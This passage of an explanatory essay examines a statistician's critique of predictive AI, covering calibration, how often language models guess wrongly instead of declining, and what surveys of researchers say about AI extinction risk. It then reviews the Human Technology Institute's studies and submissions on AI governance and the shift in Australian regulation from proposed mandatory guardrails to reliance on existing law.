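Software can check every step of a proof, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas without harm, as long as the checker catches them. Her claim about empirical causes concerns problems that have no such checker, such as the obesity graph. A language model might propose a better graph than the researchers did, but the survey data still could not distinguish the two graphs above, however clever the model was. Somebody would have to run the experiment, which could take years. AI could help to design it and choose what to measure, which is roughly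 its role in Cripps's cycle.

Even in empirical science, though, predictions that don't explain causes can be very useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction. It was already in wide use when Cripps gave her talk, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists often need to know a protein's shape, whether or not the system can explain why the protein folds that way. Cripps's claim holds best for questions about the effects of an intervention, which are the questions that most concern her in social policy.

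### How often models guess

Cripps's other reason was that predictive AI's treatment of uncertainty is "rudimentary at best but most commonly non-existent". One way to test how a system treats uncertainty is to check its *calibration*. In a well-calibrated system, for example, predictions given a 70% probability turn out to be true 70% of the time.

Language models do calculate probabilities, but for which word comes next rather than for whether a statement is true. On multiple-choice questions the next word is the answer, so its probability comes close to measuring how likely the answer is to be right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that, on a set of such questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but matched it less well after the later training that made it a better assistant. So "non-existent" was wrong for at least one leading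 model when Cripps spoke, although people used the less well calibrated version.

More recent figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis measure something simpler. They show how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

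A low guessing rate can make a model's answers much more reliable. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a 59% guessing rate would also give about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers would be right. The one with a 4% guessing rate would give fewer than two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers would be right. These are not the real models' scores, because the real models don't know equally much.

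Gemini 4 Argon's result shows that a language model can often recognise the limits of its knowledge, which contradicts the strong form of Cripps's charge. GPT-6.2 Astra's result supports a weaker form, that a very capable model may still guess without indicating it. Even a rate of 4% falls short of what Cripps asks for. In the drilling example, the company needed to know whether the chance of granite was above or below 14%, and a system that only answers or declines can't provide that information.

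### Extinction warnings and the 5% figure

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI executives joined experts in warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", which they ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. Cripps, a statistician, replied that these people were "not a random sample" of experts, because the media had chosen them for a view that makes headlines. In the talk she added that a survey had found that "less than 5%" of AI experts agreed with the warning. According to a footnote in the paper, only 5% of the experts surveyed in 2022 said that AI presented an existential risk.

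She is right about the sampling, but she misreads the 5% as the share of researchers who saw a risk. The survey she names is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), to which 738 machine learning researchers responded. It asked them to imagine AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability they gave to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%.

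At least half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 48% put it at 10% or more. A quarter gave it no chance, and 9% thought it at least as likely as not, according to Grace (2023) in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, warned against this misreading in that post, eight months before Cripps's talk. The survey also could not have measured agreement with the executives' warning, because it closed nine months before they issued it.

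The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had similar results. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

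Cripps could find better support in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But it suggests that the executives' priorities were unusual, even if it wasn't unusual to believe there was some risk.

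Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is among the critics of the AI Impacts surveys and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that asking questions in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many researchers like him refused, the results would overstate the concern. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. Refusals would not make Cripps's figure correct either. Even if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey would have answered below 10%, more than 5% of all those invited would still have answered 10% or more.

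A better objection comes from Cripps's own work. Nobody has a tested model of how advanced AI would affect human survival, so this looks like a case of knowledge uncertainty, where she says no probability can be given. The answers ranged from zero to more than 50%, as one would expect if people were guessing. But that argument makes the 5% figure as unreliable for reassurance as for alarm. And if the number does mean something, her rule for decisions is to weigh it against what is at stake, and a 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

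Cripps told her audience that AI had "a potential for incredible misuse", and the paper says that hype is no reason to be complacent about this. The researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed had similar concerns. Their most common worries were malicious use (11%) and incorrect or inappropriate use (10%).

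## The Human Technology Institute on AI governance and law in Australia

Cripps's colleagues at HTI are also concerned about malicious and careless uses of AI. They work on AI governance, which is the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or state controls the use of AI. Lauren Solomon and Nicholas Davis wrote HTI's major study of the subject, *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023), and take sole responsibility for it. Cripps is not named as a contributor and did not sign the foreword.

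### A survey of company leaders

The study came out of HTI's Artificial Intelligence Corporate Governance Program, which began in October 2022. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, funds the program, and its advisory partners are the consultancy KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian, according to HTI's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023). KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin sell advice to companies, so they could profit from a finding that boards need more of it. The finding is therefore worth checking against other surveys, though this interest alone is no reason to dismiss it.

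Between December 2022 and April 2023, the Human Technology Institute (HTI) gathered views from more than 300 Australian company directors and executives through surveys, structured interviews and workshops. About two-thirds of organisations were using AI or planning to, and most lacked a systematic way of governing it. HTI's *Advancing AI Corporate Governance in Australia* lists the five most common uses as customer service, marketing and sales, clerical work, human resources, and product development. HTI counts three of the five as directly affecting consumers, employees or potential employees. Recruitment comes close to Cripps's more serious scenario, because a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects suffers the harm and may never find out why.

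The two-thirds figure combines organisations using AI with those planning to, so the share already using it was smaller. If 300 randomly chosen organisations had answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, but that allows only for chance variation in which organisations were chosen. Executives who take part in a study of AI governance may well come from companies that already use AI, which would make the figure too high. Hidden use would make it too low. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, HTI's submission to a federal consultation, noted that AI often comes built into other firms' software and that some employees use it without management's knowledge.

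The Governance Institute's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025), which drew on 344 respondents and five case studies, also found gaps in governance, insufficient training and uncertainty about how to measure the return on investment. Its respondents held a wide range of roles in organisations of different sizes, whereas HTI had surveyed directors and executives. Directors may know of policies that employees don't follow or haven't heard of, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether governance improved between 2023 and 2025.

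*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a later HTI submission (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), reports that only 23% of the organisations surveyed for the 2024 Australian Responsible AI Index had specific measures for overseeing and controlling AI. The general finding looks sound because three surveys support it, but the exact percentages don't look reliable.

### What directors must do

Solomon and Davis identify three sources of harm from AI. A system can fail, for example by giving wrong or biased answers. People can use it maliciously or misleadingly, as in a scam. Or an organisation can overuse it, for instance by monitoring its staff more closely than it has good reason to.

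Cripps's demand that systems account for uncertainty mostly addresses failure. It would help with overuse only where an organisation bases decisions on outputs that are too uncertain to support them. For example, a camera that recognised every shopper correctly and reported its confidence perfectly would still invade their privacy.

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act already requires directors to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same position at the same company. The section doesn't mention AI, but it covers decisions about AI like any others. It also protects a business judgement made in good faith and without a personal interest, provided that the director was properly informed and rationally believed the decision was in the company's best interests. A director who asks how often an AI system is wrong, and in which cases, is better placed to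 rely on that protection.

However, directors owe this duty to the company, not to the people its software rejects. Harm to outsiders matters under section 180 mainly when it could also harm the company, through a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. The people affected have to rely on other laws. When the study came out, Solomon said that AI was not operating in a "regulatory Wild West", because privacy, consumer, discrimination, negligence, cyber security and workplace safety law all applied. She and Davis found that corporate leaders were largely unaware of this.

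They recommend that corporate leaders adopt an AI strategy, build suitable governance systems, acquire the necessary expertise, and create a people-centred culture. The Human Technology Institute announced a shorter summary for the same audience in *A quick guide to AI governance in Australia* (November 2023).

None of the four actions requires an AI system to state how uncertain its answers are, as Cripps asks. They concern how a company organises itself, so a board could carry out all four and still buy software that labels an applicant "high risk" without giving a probability. HTI does say that the programme should support "accurate and effective AI systems", but a system's overall accuracy doesn't show how uncertain any one answer is. The four actions are still useful for her purpose, because a probability does little good if nobody in the company can interpret it or has the authority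 to act on it.

### HTI's proposals to the government

In June 2023 the federal government asked for views on how to regulate AI. Davis and his two co-authors replied in August with six recommendations:

1. Develop a national strategy for regulating AI.
2. Carry out the reforms that earlier official reviews had already proposed.
3. Look for gaps in the law where AI could do serious harm.
4. Appoint an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business.
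5. Create an assurance framework for private companies, which would set out how to assess an AI system's risks and controls.
6. Pass an Australian AI Act.

The proposed Act was fairly modest. It would define key terms, establish the commissioner and let the minister make rules, but it would not contain every legal duty concerning AI. Davis and colleagues wanted the law to be *technology-neutral* by default, so that the same duty would apply whatever tool someone used. They made exceptions for technologies with unusual dangers, such as facial recognition, for which they favoured HTI's own model law. That law would require an impact assessment and prohibit high-risk uses, with limited exceptions.

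The Australian Human Rights Commission had already proposed a commissioner in 2021, and the submission discloses that two of its three authors were responsible for that proposal. Australia's Human Rights Commissioner later made the same recommendation to an inquiry into public-sector AI, according to Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP, *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*.

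Davis and colleagues also proposed ranking risks by severity and likelihood, which correspond closely to the utilities and probabilities in Cripps's decision rule. Her formula leaves open what counts as harm. HTI defines it by people's legal rights, so an organisation can't dismiss a risk by giving no weight to the person who bears it. In the submission's example, racial discrimination in a home loan application is worse than an unwanted advertisement for a soft drink.

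The second submission came in October 2024, after the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The guardrails included duties to test systems, manage risks, keep records, allow human control and let people challenge decisions. Farthing and colleagues, who included Santow but not Cripps, broadly supported them and recommended changes.

Their first concern was how to decide which systems are high-risk. A list of sensitive sectors would class software that orders a hospital's stationery as high-risk, and might miss a supermarket tool that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles. They preferred to weigh several factors, including the setting, the effect on human rights, and how severe and likely the harm would be. A company would assess its own systems but could ask an independent authority to check the result.

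The human rights basis doesn't always fit with maximising expected utility. Most rights can be restricted for a legitimate purpose if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, which involves some weighing. But Farthing and colleagues note that some rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. Maximising expected utility could justify violating even these if the benefits were large enough, unless someone assigned the violation infinitely negative utility.

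They also wanted organisations to be liable by default for the decisions they use AI to make. Someone refused a loan would not have to work out which of several software suppliers had made the mistake. The lender would have to show that another company was responsible. People with another legal ground to sue could add a breach of the guardrails to their claim.

For most high-risk systems, the submission favoured outside auditors over self-certification, though it noted that there was no settled way to audit AI yet. The danger had been shown under a New York City law on hiring algorithms, when some companies avoided the required audits or didn't publish poor results. The submission also called for plans to shut systems down safely, consultation with the people affected, and no blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies.

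### Choosing the right tool

Cripps's name is not on either submission, or on HTI's submission to the Senate's inquiry into AI, which Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists under Santow's name. No submission or testimony of her own to these processes has been found. Her clearest statement on regulation is in the *Conversation* article, where she and her colleagues agreed that Australia needed to reform its laws and make new rules for potentially dangerous AI. They added that it was "just as important to choose the right tool for the job".

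Davis and Santow also signed that article, two months before their first submission to the government. The submission mentions the choice of algorithm as one of the human decisions that shape an AI system, but none of its six recommendations would require an organisation to justify that choice. The later submission gives no settled view on general-purpose AI, which includes the language models Cripps had criticised 16 months earlier.

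HTI's advice on testing shows why the choice of tool, and the information it provides, could matter. Farthing and colleagues proposed that developers do the initial tests, and that a company using the system be able to rely on those tests if it keeps to the intended use. Suppose a developer tests software that flags 95% of fraudulent insurance claims and wrongly flags 6% of honest ones, the same error rates as for Cripps's core sample. If half the claims in the test are fraudulent, a flagged claim is fraudulent 94% of the time. If an insurer then uses the software as intended, but only one in 50 of its claims is fraudulent, a flagged claim is fraudulent only 24% of the time.

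The software and its purpose haven't changed. The insurer could follow HTI's rule and still accuse about three honest customers for every dishonest one. HTI also wants companies to monitor systems after deployment, which should eventually expose the problem, but some customers would already have suffered. A requirement to report the probability of fraud for each claim, and to test those probabilities on the insurer's own customers, would expose it earlier. This requirement would fit easily within a guardrail on testing, so Cripps's argument and HTI's legal proposals are compatible, though neither submission combined them.

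### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

In September 2024, alongside the proposed mandatory guardrails, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that companies could adopt immediately. It also had ten guardrails, and according to Farthing and colleagues, the only significant difference was that it asked organisations to consult the people affected.

In November the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models.

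In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete. In October the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance based on six practices. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing law, a change the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has also documented. The government announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise regulators.

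HTI's main proposals have therefore had mixed results:

| HTI's proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technology-neutral law as the default | Government policy |
| Review of gaps in existing law | Under way, one area of law at a time |
| Independent AI Commissioner | Not created; the AI Safety Institute does some of the same work inside a government department |
| Assurance framework for private companies | Voluntary guidance instead |
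| Australian AI Act | Not passed |
| Mandatory guardrails, with HTI's changes | Dropped |

The argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers most of what AI does, and that regulators can apply it in the sectors they know. AI-specific duties could duplicate existing ones and discourage investment. The Productivity Commission regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort, and estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) compared AI to other general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. But electricity is subject to its own detailed safety rules as well as general consumer law, so the comparison does little to show whether AI needs rules of its own.

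The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported regulation, but called for rules that encourage innovation and productivity and stay fit for purpose as the technology advances.

HTI's own evidence gives some support for relying on existing law. Davis and colleagues describe Trivago, a hotel booking site that told customers it would help them find the cheapest rates, while its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking companies paid it. Customers overpaid by $38 million, and a court imposed penalties of $44.7 million under ordinary consumer law, without needing an AI Act.

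Robodebt, a government scheme to recover welfare payments, shows the weakness of relying on remedies after the fact. It made automated decisions with serious consequences, though it didn't use AI. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, and so to have hidden income while on benefits. This treated a rough estimate as an observation, the same error that Cripps found in the simulated visa system. Existing law prohibited it, but the scheme began in 2015 and the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until late 2019.

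Farthing and colleagues had already responded in 2024 to the argument for relying on existing law. They accepted that such law applies to AI but said that amending it piece by piece would not be enough. It was unclear, for example, how the defences in consumer law would work when a product has many suppliers and a fault appears only after the sale. Most small businesses were exempt from the Privacy Act. Because Australian law was weaker, Meta did not offer Australians the choice it gave Europeans to refuse the use of their personal data to train its AI.

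These are good reasons to change particular laws, but they don't prove that Australia needs a separate AI Act, because Parliament could remove the privacy exemption or clarify consumer law directly. The stronger argument for the guardrails is that a duty to test applies before harm occurs, while most existing laws provide a remedy once someone has suffered harm and can prove it. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, also criticised the Productivity Commission for applying conventional governance principles to AI.

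Some specific reforms have gone ahead. Amendments passed in 2024 require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make. This gives people general information about a system, but not the explanation of their own case that HTI wanted, or any indication of how uncertain the decision was.

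In June 2026 the Human Technology Institute (HTI) objected to a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disability. In *Our recent policy submissions*, HTI describes the scope of automated decision-making in the bill as "unprecedented" and asks for amendments to protect human oversight and participants' right to a meaningful review. On 20 August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI, according to the campaign group GetUp, so Parliament can again examine whether to rely on existing law or pass new legislation.
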